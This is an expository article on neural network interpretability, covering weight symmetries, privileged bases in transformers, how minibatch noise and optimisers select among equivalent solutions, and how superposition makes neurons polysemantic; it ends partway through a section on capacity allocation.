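# Interpretability of the internal representations that stochastic gradient training produces

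## How networks are trained on random samples, and what it means to explain them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the function fits a collection of examples. Interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what the fitted function computes internally, and how. This is hard because the procedure improves almost nothing except the match between outputs and examples, so any order inside the network is a by-product.

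*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) starts with the task of telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers (red, green and blue for every pixel), and the task is to find a function that turns those numbers into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Training adjusts the function to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. Some of the labelled pictures are held out of training as test data, because a network that had merely memorised its training pictures would score perfectly on them but might fail on new ones.

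### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A network computes its answer in layers. In the simplest useful case, the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result separately. A second matrix then turns those hidden numbers into the output:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h + b_2.$$

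Each entry of $h$ is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. A layer's representation is the way its activations encode information about the input. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the extra layer would add nothing to what the network can compute.

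Most large language models are transformers, which cut text into short pieces, or tokens, and carry a running vector for each token through all the layers. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

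$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP block is the two-layer network from above, and its hidden units are called the transformer's "neurons". Each block adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the input vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel, and many neurons share it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

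### The training step

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights in one long list, and $L(\theta)$ for the loss averaged over the whole training set. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Computing it exactly takes a pass through all the data for every single step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random sample $B$ of the examples, the minibatch, and steps down the slope it measures there:

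$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_B(\theta_t), \qquad g_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the minibatch gradient. The procedure then repeats with a new minibatch.

The gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full-dataset gradient, $g_B - \nabla L$. It averages to zero because the examples are drawn at random. For a batch much smaller than the dataset, its covariance is roughly $\Sigma(\theta)/|B|$, where $\Sigma(\theta)$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The typical size of the noise therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{|B|}$, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. A batch that contains every example has no noise. Researchers can therefore use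 full-batch training to check where a difficulty comes from, since minibatches cannot be the cause of anything that still appears there.

Later sections refer to two common modifications of stochastic gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which favours solutions with small weights.

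### Many weight settings, one function

The loss depends on a network's weights only through its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

The cleanest illustration is a two-layer network without the nonlinearity, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and slip it and its inverse in between the layers:

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

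The output is the same for every input, but the hidden vector has changed from $h$ to $Qh$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) opens with this example of a network symmetry, which is a change to the weights that does not change the function the network computes.

Suppose such a network predicts the price of a flat, with one hidden neuron carrying the floor area $a$ and the other the distance to the nearest station $d$. Choose $Q$ so that the first neuron carries $a + d$ and the second $a - d$. If the original prediction was $w_1 a + w_2 d$, the output layer now needs the weights $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ and $(w_1 - w_2)/2$ to keep every prediction the same. The new neurons are harder to label than the original ones, because $a + d$ and $a - d$ have no common names, but we cannot distinguish the two networks by their output error.

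This freedom is large. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the full set of perfect solutions for two-layer linear networks. As an illustration, they chose one that still solves the task even though its hidden activations, for a set of items in a hierarchy, trace the shape of an elephant.

A preference for small weights removes much of the freedom in how the hidden layer represents items, but it doesn't settle what each neuron represents. Braun and colleagues proved that, among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data completely determine how similar any two items look in the hidden layer. The hidden space can still be rotated or reflected, which preserves every distance and angle between items but changes what individual neurons carry. A researcher who compares whole patterns of activation can therefore draw more reliable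 conclusions here than one who inspects neurons one at a time.

This analysis does not refer to a learning algorithm. There are many equivalent solutions because of the architecture combined with an objective that scores only outputs, and they would exist even without minibatch noise. The algorithm does, however, affect which of these solutions training reaches.

### Where the axes mean something

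Restoring the nonlinearity removes most of the freedom. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so adding a rotation before ReLU and undoing it afterward can now change the network's output.

Zhao and colleagues list much smaller sets of symmetries for layers of this kind. One can always swap two neurons along with their connections. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With the S-shaped function tanh, one can flip the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. None of these changes mixes the contents of two neurons. The neuron axes of an MLP block are therefore special directions, called a privileged basis,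 which is why it is sensible to try looking at single neurons. This doesn't guarantee that each neuron carries one concept.

The residual stream has no such built-in axes. Blocks only multiply it by matrices on the way in and add to it on the way out. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged (normalisation complicates this slightly). On this argument, coordinate 17 of the stream should mean no more than a direction picked at random.

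Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. They measured kurtosis, which captures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It should be 3 if the features point in random directions, but in their model it was far higher. Kurtosis stayed high when they replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. They then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream fell to 3. Transformers therefore do not need the special coordinates, but ordinary training produces them. By elimination, they suspected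 the optimiser, Adam, which rescales its steps separately for each weight and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also learned slowest and predicted worst by the end, so this comparison alone leaves some doubt. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, removes most of that doubt. He started pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head and therefore computed the same function. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

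We can trace these giant coordinates fairly precisely to Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling. A researcher who noticed them would naturally ask what they represent, but Kaul and colleagues suspect that they represent nothing in the input.

### Features, circuits and how strong an explanation is

Researchers hope to find units called features inside a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes and uses, though researchers disagree about any stricter definition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as directions in a layer's activations, which are weighted combinations of neurons, with a single neuron as the simplest case. Barez and colleagues also allow curved structures, and they require a feature to affect the behaviour associated with a concept as well as signal the concept's presence.

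A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons that Olah's group studied neuron by neuron. One neuron in its middle layers detects cars, and the weights leading into it show that it does this by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top.

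Claims about parts of a network vary in strength. The weakest describe what activates a part. Researchers collect the images that activate a neuron most, or they generate one by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google researchers generated an image for an InceptionV1 neuron that showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron was more likely detecting fur texture.

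That guess could be wrong about images nobody had looked at yet, and a prediction about new inputs is worth more than a description because it can fail in this way. The guess broadly held up when the researchers checked it against real photographs. One of the pictures that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to dog fur. Olah and colleagues tested InceptionV1's curve detectors in a similar way, by drawing artificial curves at many angles, and found that each neuron responded only near its expected orientation. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one detector's response weakened as the next detector in the family started to respond.

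An explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong about the part's role, since a neuron may track curves reliably without the rest of the network using it. The most demanding standard is to predict what happens when someone changes the part. Olah and colleagues argue that if you understand a circuit, you should be able to say what editing its weights will do. They set all the weights of the curve detectors by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result largely mimicked the original neurons. Even so, they could not rule out that the originals occasionally fire for something else. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention can confirm one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

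### The neuron for cats and cars

One neuron in InceptionV1, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, became the best-known obstacle to such explanations. In 2017, the Google researchers generated a varied set of images for it and got cats, foxes and car bodies. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. They considered whether cat faces and car fronts might share a subtle visual trait, but rejected the idea because the generated images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things.

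Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. Those things may turn out to be related, and in 2026 researchers reinterpreted one neuron that had been described this way. Olah and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions.

Whatever its cause, polysemanticity causes the most trouble when researchers try to interpret circuits. If two neurons each have one meaning, the weight between them measures how strongly one feature counts as evidence for another. If each has five meanings, that single number represents 25 connections at once, as Olah and colleagues worked out, and nobody can consider them separately.

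## How minibatch noise chooses among networks that compute the same thing

Many sets of weights compute the same function, and training ends at one of them. Minibatch sampling partly determines which one, because networks with equal loss can differ in how much their gradients vary from one minibatch to the next.

### The effective loss

When the weights fit the data as well as they can, the gradient over the full dataset is zero, so full-batch gradient descent stops. A minibatch gradient is usually nonzero even then, because labels are partly unpredictable and each example pushes the weights towards fitting its own label. These pushes average to zero over the dataset, but they keep the weights moving, and over many steps the weights can drift in a consistent direction.

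Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe this drift with an effective loss, a function whose smooth downhill path approximates the path of SGD. The derivation starts from the finite length of a training step. A gradient descent step follows the slope at its starting point all the way, whereas a continuous descent would keep correcting its direction. After one step the two differ by about $\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding $\frac{\eta}{4}\|g\|^2$ to the loss cancels the difference, because the gradient of that extra term is $\frac{\eta}{2}Hg$. Ziyin and colleagues apply this correction to every minibatch and take the average:

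$$F(\theta) = L(\theta) + \gamma\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\|g_B(\theta)\|^2.$$

The middle term is weight decay with strength $\gamma$. The last term penalises large minibatch gradients in proportion to the learning rate. They call its pull on the weights an entropic force, after forces in physics that come from random motion rather than energy.

The mean squared minibatch gradient splits into two parts:

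$$\mathbb{E}_B\|g_B\|^2 = \|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{|B|}.$$

The first part also appears in full-batch training, but it vanishes wherever the loss is at a minimum. The second is the total variance of the gradient noise. So once the loss reaches a minimum, any remaining selection by this term comes from the minibatches.

Ziyin and colleagues saw a sign of the penalty in a ResNet-18 image classifier. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, the gradients grew, as expected if the higher rate had been keeping them small.

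### Two weights, then two neurons

The smallest example is the network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, trained on labels equal to $4x$ plus random noise. Every pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ with product 4 fits equally well. The error on each example is then its label noise $\varepsilon$, and the derivatives of the squared error with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $-2\varepsilon w_2 x$ and $-2\varepsilon w_1 x$. The expected squared gradient is therefore proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This sum is 8 for $(2, 2)$ and 17 for $(4, 1)$, so the noise favours $(2, 2)$.

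We can see the drift in a single step. Let $s$ be the error times the input, averaged over the minibatch. SGD changes $w_1$ to $w_1 + 2\eta s w_2$ and $w_2$ to $w_2 + 2\eta s w_1$, and a line of algebra gives

$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 \;\longrightarrow\; (1 - 4\eta^2 s^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2).$$

For small steps, the imbalance shrinks whether $s$ is positive or negative, so noise that averages to zero can still shrink it consistently. When each step uses the full dataset, $s$ is zero at the minimum and the imbalance stops changing. The drift is slow. If inputs and label noise have unit variance, training on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.001 takes roughly 170,000 steps to halve the imbalance, and batches of ten take ten times as many.

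Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Learning the identity* with a target product of 1. Each run quickly reached the curve of perfect solutions, then moved slowly along it to $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$.

Weight decay would pick $(2, 2)$ as well, since it also penalises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. In larger networks, minibatch noise and weight decay favour different weights. For ReLU networks, Ziyin and colleagues proved that at minima of the effective loss without weight decay, the mean squared gradient is the same in every layer, and the same for each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay alone equalises the squared weights instead. Balancing a single ReLU neuron sets only the scale of its weights and doesn't change what it responds to, so the neuron becomes no easier to interpret.

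Linear layers give the noise more to choose between. Recall the network that predicts the price of a flat from floor area $a$ and distance to the station $d$. Suppose $a$ and $d$ are independent with unit variance, and the price is $a - d$ plus noise. For a two-layer linear network with one output, the same calculation gives a score of

$$\|W_2\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|h\|^2.$$

A network whose two neurons carry $a$ and $d$ scores 6. One whose neurons carry $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-d)/\sqrt{2}$ also scores 6, because rotating or reflecting the hidden layer does not change the size of the gradients. But a network with a single active neuron carrying $a - d$ scores 4. The noise therefore favours this last network, which represents only the predicted price and not area and distance separately. It is simpler, but someone looking for the concept of floor area would be more likely to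 find it in the first network.

### When separately trained networks agree

Ziyin and colleagues extended this reasoning to deep linear networks that sit inside a larger fixed network:

$$f(x) = M^O\, W_D \cdots W_1\, M^I x.$$

Training changes only the $W$ matrices. The outer matrices can be any invertible matrices, and they stand in for the surrounding layers. Two such networks can have different depths, widths and outer matrices, and each can receive the inputs through its own invertible transformation, which roughly models two kinds of data about the same things. By the theorem, with no weight decay and a vanishingly small learning rate, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale at the global minimum of the effective loss.

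Most networks that fit the data equally well do not match in this way. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) point out in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a matching solution almost always destroys the match.

The proof uses the fact that no such insertion can lower the gradient term at its minimum. This forces the correlations among a layer's activations to mirror, up to scale, the correlations among the gradients flowing back to that layer:

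$$\mathbb{E}[h h^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[\nabla_h \ell\, \nabla_h \ell^\top].$$

The product of the layers must also equal the right function. These two conditions determine everything except a rotation. The part they determine depends on the underlying data, the target and the label noise, but not on the outer matrices or the transformation of the inputs, which cancel out.

This locates the minimum of the effective loss but does not show that SGD reaches it. SGD did come close in experiments, where six-layer linear and tanh networks, trained separately on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits, ended up aligned at every pair of layers.

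Weight decay is one of six ways Ziyin and Chuang give to break the match. It balances weight size across the layers, and each hidden layer then keeps a trace of the form in which its network received the inputs. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result that small weights determine the similarities between items. Weight decay gives each network a definite geometry, but that geometry differs between networks with different views of the data.

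Removing the noise also breaks the match. Under continuous gradient descent, the initial imbalance between neighbouring layers never changes, so the trained networks still depend on their random starting weights. The match also fails if the two networks' labels are transformed differently, if each dataset contains features the other lacks, or if training stalls before the global minimum. The matching solution may also lie where the loss curves too steeply for SGD with a finite learning rate to settle.

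The result bears on the Platonic representation hypothesis, a much broader conjecture proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that large models trained on more and more data come to represent the world in the same way, even across architectures and kinds of data. For example, a language model represents a caption somewhat as a vision model represents the picture. Ziyin and Chuang put the measured alignment in real models at only around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Huh's group had suggested that growing capacity, a preference for simple solutions or training on many tasks drives the convergence. The theorem adds a mechanism that needs none of these, but it doesn't show that this mechanism produces the measured alignment. Weight decay is common in practice, real networks are nonlinear, and separate training runs can even settle on different algorithms.

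Even a perfect match holds only up to rotation, so we could not use it to transfer a label from a neuron in one network to a neuron in the other. Networks can also agree on a representation that does not match human concepts. In the flat-price example, every network would learn the same price direction and discard floor area.

### Layers that undo each other

Arditi and colleagues tested the theory on the simple task of returning the input. Their network computes $(I + W_2)(I + W_1)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting all the weights to zero solves the task, and so does any pair of layers in which the second undoes the first. They trained such networks on inputs with 16 coordinates, using the input plus random noise as the label.

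When every coordinate had the same label noise, the first layer came out close to a rotation, different for each random start, and the second layer rotated everything back. Unequal noise added a stretch. With $G = (I+W_1)^\top(I+W_1)$, and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ for the covariance of the label noise, the gradient term is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,G + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\varepsilon G^{-1}),$$

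which is smallest at $G = \Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The first layer should therefore stretch each coordinate by the fourth root of its noise variance. If one coordinate has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches it twice as much and the second layer shrinks it back. The trained networks followed this law closely. Weight decay moved the stretch factors nearer to one, but with unequal noise the theory predicts that no finite amount of it brings the weights to zero.

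Someone who examined only the first layer would find the same pattern of stretching in every training run. The pattern reflects how unpredictable the labels are and contributes nothing to the network's function, which is to leave its input unchanged. Such uneven noise is probably normal in language, where, as Ziyin and colleagues point out, a word like "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are harder. In theory, depth limits the problem somewhat, because in longer chains of layers only the first and last carry the noise-dependent stretch, and those between them only rotate and rescale. The results of a three-layer experiment were consistent with this.

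The outcome is different if each weight matrix is itself a product, $W = AB$. The gradient for $A$ is then proportional to $B$, and the gradient for $B$ to $A$, so all the gradient noise disappears when both are zero. These networks collapsed to zero weights without any weight decay. Arditi and colleagues saw the same collapse in networks with a ReLU between $B$ and $A$, which is essentially the MLP block of a transformer. In realistic architectures, then, noise may switch off idle blocks instead of leaving them to cancel each other out. That would make the network easier to interpret.

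Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet know in general when the effective loss predicts what SGD will find. The experiments used fresh examples at every step, a constant learning rate and no momentum or Adam. The learned matrices also departed from the prediction in some cases where the inputs and the label noise varied along different axes.

### Sparse and low-rank solutions

The collapse to zero belongs to a wider pull towards simple solutions. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient (with ReLU and no bias terms), and therefore no noise, so once it gets there it stays. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, review several results of this type. Feng Chen and colleagues found that noise draws weights towards states in which neurons vanish or become redundant.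 Scott Pesme and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by a product of weights, $\theta_j = u_j v_j$, and proved that noise makes the solution sparser, with fewer inputs playing a role. In deep linear networks, Wang and Jacot showed that SGD noise does not let the weights jump from a lower rank back to a higher one. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses.)

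But gradient descent has a pull towards simplicity of its own, and it is easy to credit the noise with it. Start a two-layer linear network from very small weights and let it learn a target matrix. The target splits into independent modes, each with a strength $s$, and the network's strength $w$ in each mode grows as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w).$$

The time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong modes first. Its rank rises one step at a time, with plateaus in between. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because on each plateau the weights stay near a saddle point of the loss.

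Corlouer and colleagues added minibatch noise to this picture. The noise along each mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Without label noise, the peak in a two-layer network comes at exactly half the mode's final strength. The noise then fades to zero. In their experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order but took longer. A burst of noise thus indicates that the network is learning something, while the preference for strong modes comes from gradient descent and the small starting weights. Their equations assume that neighbouring layers are already balanced, which removes the freedom that the effective loss acts on. Their result is therefore compatible with Ziyin's theorem, because noise can influence how the layers divide each function between them without changing the sequence of functions.

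Noise matters more when an optimiser discards the size of the gradient. Muon, a recent optimiser that performs well on large models, keeps the directions of each gradient matrix but sets all their strengths to one. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that full-batch Muon learns all the modes in parallel, and that small batches restore the one-at-a-time order. For a single number, this amounts to taking its sign, so 0.1 and 0.4 both become $+1$. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before taking the sign, the averages become about 0.08 and 0.31, close to the original 1:4 ratio.

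They also trained 20-layer diagonal networks to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 40 examples. Sign descent, the counterpart of Muon for such networks, fitted the examples with a dense, wrong solution when it used full batches, but found the five nonzero coefficients when it used one example per step. On a two-layer version with small starting weights, plain gradient descent reached the same sparse solution with full batches, single examples or added Gaussian noise. Only extremely heavy-tailed noise disrupted the training. This probably fits with Pesme's result, because noise can change little when small starting weights already lead gradient descent to a sparse solution.

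In transformers trained with Muon, the size of the effect varied a lot. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions that a matrix uses. In a small vision transformer, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention scores rose by roughly 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate to match. Because they kept the amount of text fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates, which may account for some of this small difference. A lower rank leaves fewer directions to explain, but each direction can still mix concepts, as the price direction does, and one concept can still be split into duplicated pieces, as in the fractured representations of a later section.

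### Full batches, momentum and Adam

Other comparisons suggest that randomness is often dispensable. Jonas Geiping's group, whose work Corlouer and colleagues review, matched the performance of SGD by adding an explicit gradient penalty to full-batch training. We would expect this from the effective loss, since the penalty selects the network and noise is just one way of producing that penalty. When Nikhil Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers with high noise and then switched to low noise, the networks converged to the same solution as with low noise throughout.

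In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) analysed optimisers that use past gradients as well as the current one. For SGD with momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, they found separate penalties on the squared full-batch gradient and on the gradient variance divided by the batch size. For Adam, their analysis predicts that averaging gradient sizes over more past steps pushes training towards sharper regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, when batches are large, and has the opposite effect when they are small. Small language-model experiments supported the predicted reversal. So results about noise in plain SGD do not automatically apply to Adam.

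In linear networks, minibatch noise leaves only the choice of rotation undetermined. Adam also fixes the rotation, for the same reason that it produces very large coordinates in the residual stream.

### The order of the examples

The effective loss averages over random draws of minibatches, so it leaves out any effect of their order. Order matters because each step moves the weights, which changes the next gradient. If batch $A$ comes just before batch $B$, the gradient of $B$ shifts by about $-\eta H_B g_A$. These shifts largely cancel when each pass through the data uses a new random order, but they can add up if the same order repeats.

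LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 300,000 examples, or 0.3% of all possible inputs. The runs used the same examples and starting weights and differed only in the order of the examples. With a fresh shuffle in every pass, the network memorised its examples and reached 0.30% accuracy on new ones after 5,000 passes. With a single random order repeated in every pass, it reached 99.5% after 659 passes. With an order based on steps of 99, it reached that accuracy after 487. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning altogether.

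The order of the training examples also affected which frequencies the network used. A network can do modular arithmetic by placing the numbers around circles, each with its own frequency. Under the order with steps of 99, the dominant frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. This happened with all six random seeds, even though each seed selected different examples. The fixed random order first produced a frequency of 2,205. A researcher who found frequency 101 in the weights could not explain it from the arithmetic, because it came from the order of the training examples.

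LeDoux repeated only the two successful orders with other seeds, and one of the six runs with steps of 99 failed to generalise fully. The task is also unusually favourable because, as LeDoux observes, almost any fixed order of numbers on a cycle contains a periodic pattern that a network can use for modular arithmetic, and most data contain nothing comparable.

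## Why one neuron comes to serve several concepts

A neuron like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars can arise in at least two ways. The layer may have fewer dimensions than the network has useful features, so some features have to share neurons. Or the layer may have enough dimensions, but the random initial weights led training to put two features on the same neuron. Neither explanation depends on minibatch noise. Adding neurons helps in the first case but much less in the second, so the two cases need different remedies.

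### When sharing lowers the loss

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage of room in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

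$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that carries feature $i$. To estimate that feature, the network measures how far $h$ points along the same direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so the network must either drop some features or let them overlap. Overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also changes the outputs for other features. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

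$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows with their overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that in this linear case there is never a benefit to representing more features than there are dimensions. The network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data is.

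The ReLU changes the second sum. If feature $i$ is active with value 1 and all the others are zero, the interference becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2.$$

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, because ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, works out the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single hidden number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The network recovers the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. A network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an expected error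 of $p$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage's group also trained the model with five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. On dense data, it represented the two most important features in one dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

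The corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Each direction therefore has an overlap of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ with its two neighbours and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ with the other two. Suppose that only the first feature is active, with value 1, and the bias is zero. Going round the pentagon, the five outputs before and after ReLU are

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31) \;\longrightarrow\; (1,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31).$$

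ReLU removes the two large errors but leaves two small false signals. A negative bias can reduce them, but it also weakens the true signal. To remove them completely, the network would need a bias of about $-0.45$ and longer direction vectors to compensate. It would then reproduce a feature of value 0.5 as only 0.28. The trained models ended up with a slightly negative bias.

Errors are worse when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the network outputs 0.19 for each and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The pentagon is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. With five features at 50% sparsity, only 16% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. That share rises to 80% at 90% sparsity and 98% at 99% sparsity.

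A rough calculation shows why the arrangement changes as the data become sparser. Suppose there are five equally important features that are either 0 or 1, each active with a small probability $p$, and there is no bias. Dropping three features gives an expected squared error of $3p$. Using two opposite pairs and dropping one feature gives about $p$, and the pentagon gives about $0.95p$. In both of these sharing arrangements, features that are active at the same time add further error, in proportion to $p^2$. This added error is larger for the pentagon, so the pentagon is best only when the features are very sparse.

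Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement changes abruptly because the loss curves of different arrangements cross. Gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements, so they trained each small model several times and kept the best result. The incentive to share neurons comes from sparse data, a narrow layer followed by a ReLU, and an objective that rewards every recovered feature, so even a perfect optimiser would share them. The training algorithm affects which arrangement a particular run gets stuck in.

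The data also influence which features share neurons. When two features never occurred together, the models tended to give them opposite directions. They placed features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With even less room, they merged such a pair $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The tendency to pair features that never occur together could explain a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which seldom fill the same patch of an image, although nobody has shown that it does. Because the data influence the sharing, two networks trained on similar data may mix the same features, so comparing the networks is not a reliable way to expose the mixture.

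The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinearity of its own, so it has no special axes. The pentagon can be at any angle, and the features share dimensions rather than particular neurons. If a layer does have special axes, as in an MLP block, and represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic.

### Dividing a limited capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

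$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each corner of the pentagon has a capacity of $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2) = 0.4$, so the five together have a capacity of 2, equal to the number of available dimensions. In general, the total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

When capacity is allocated to minimize the loss, a small increase in capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a whole dimension if each small increase, up to a full dimension, would lower the loss by more than that amount. It gets no capacity if even the first small increase would lower the loss by less.

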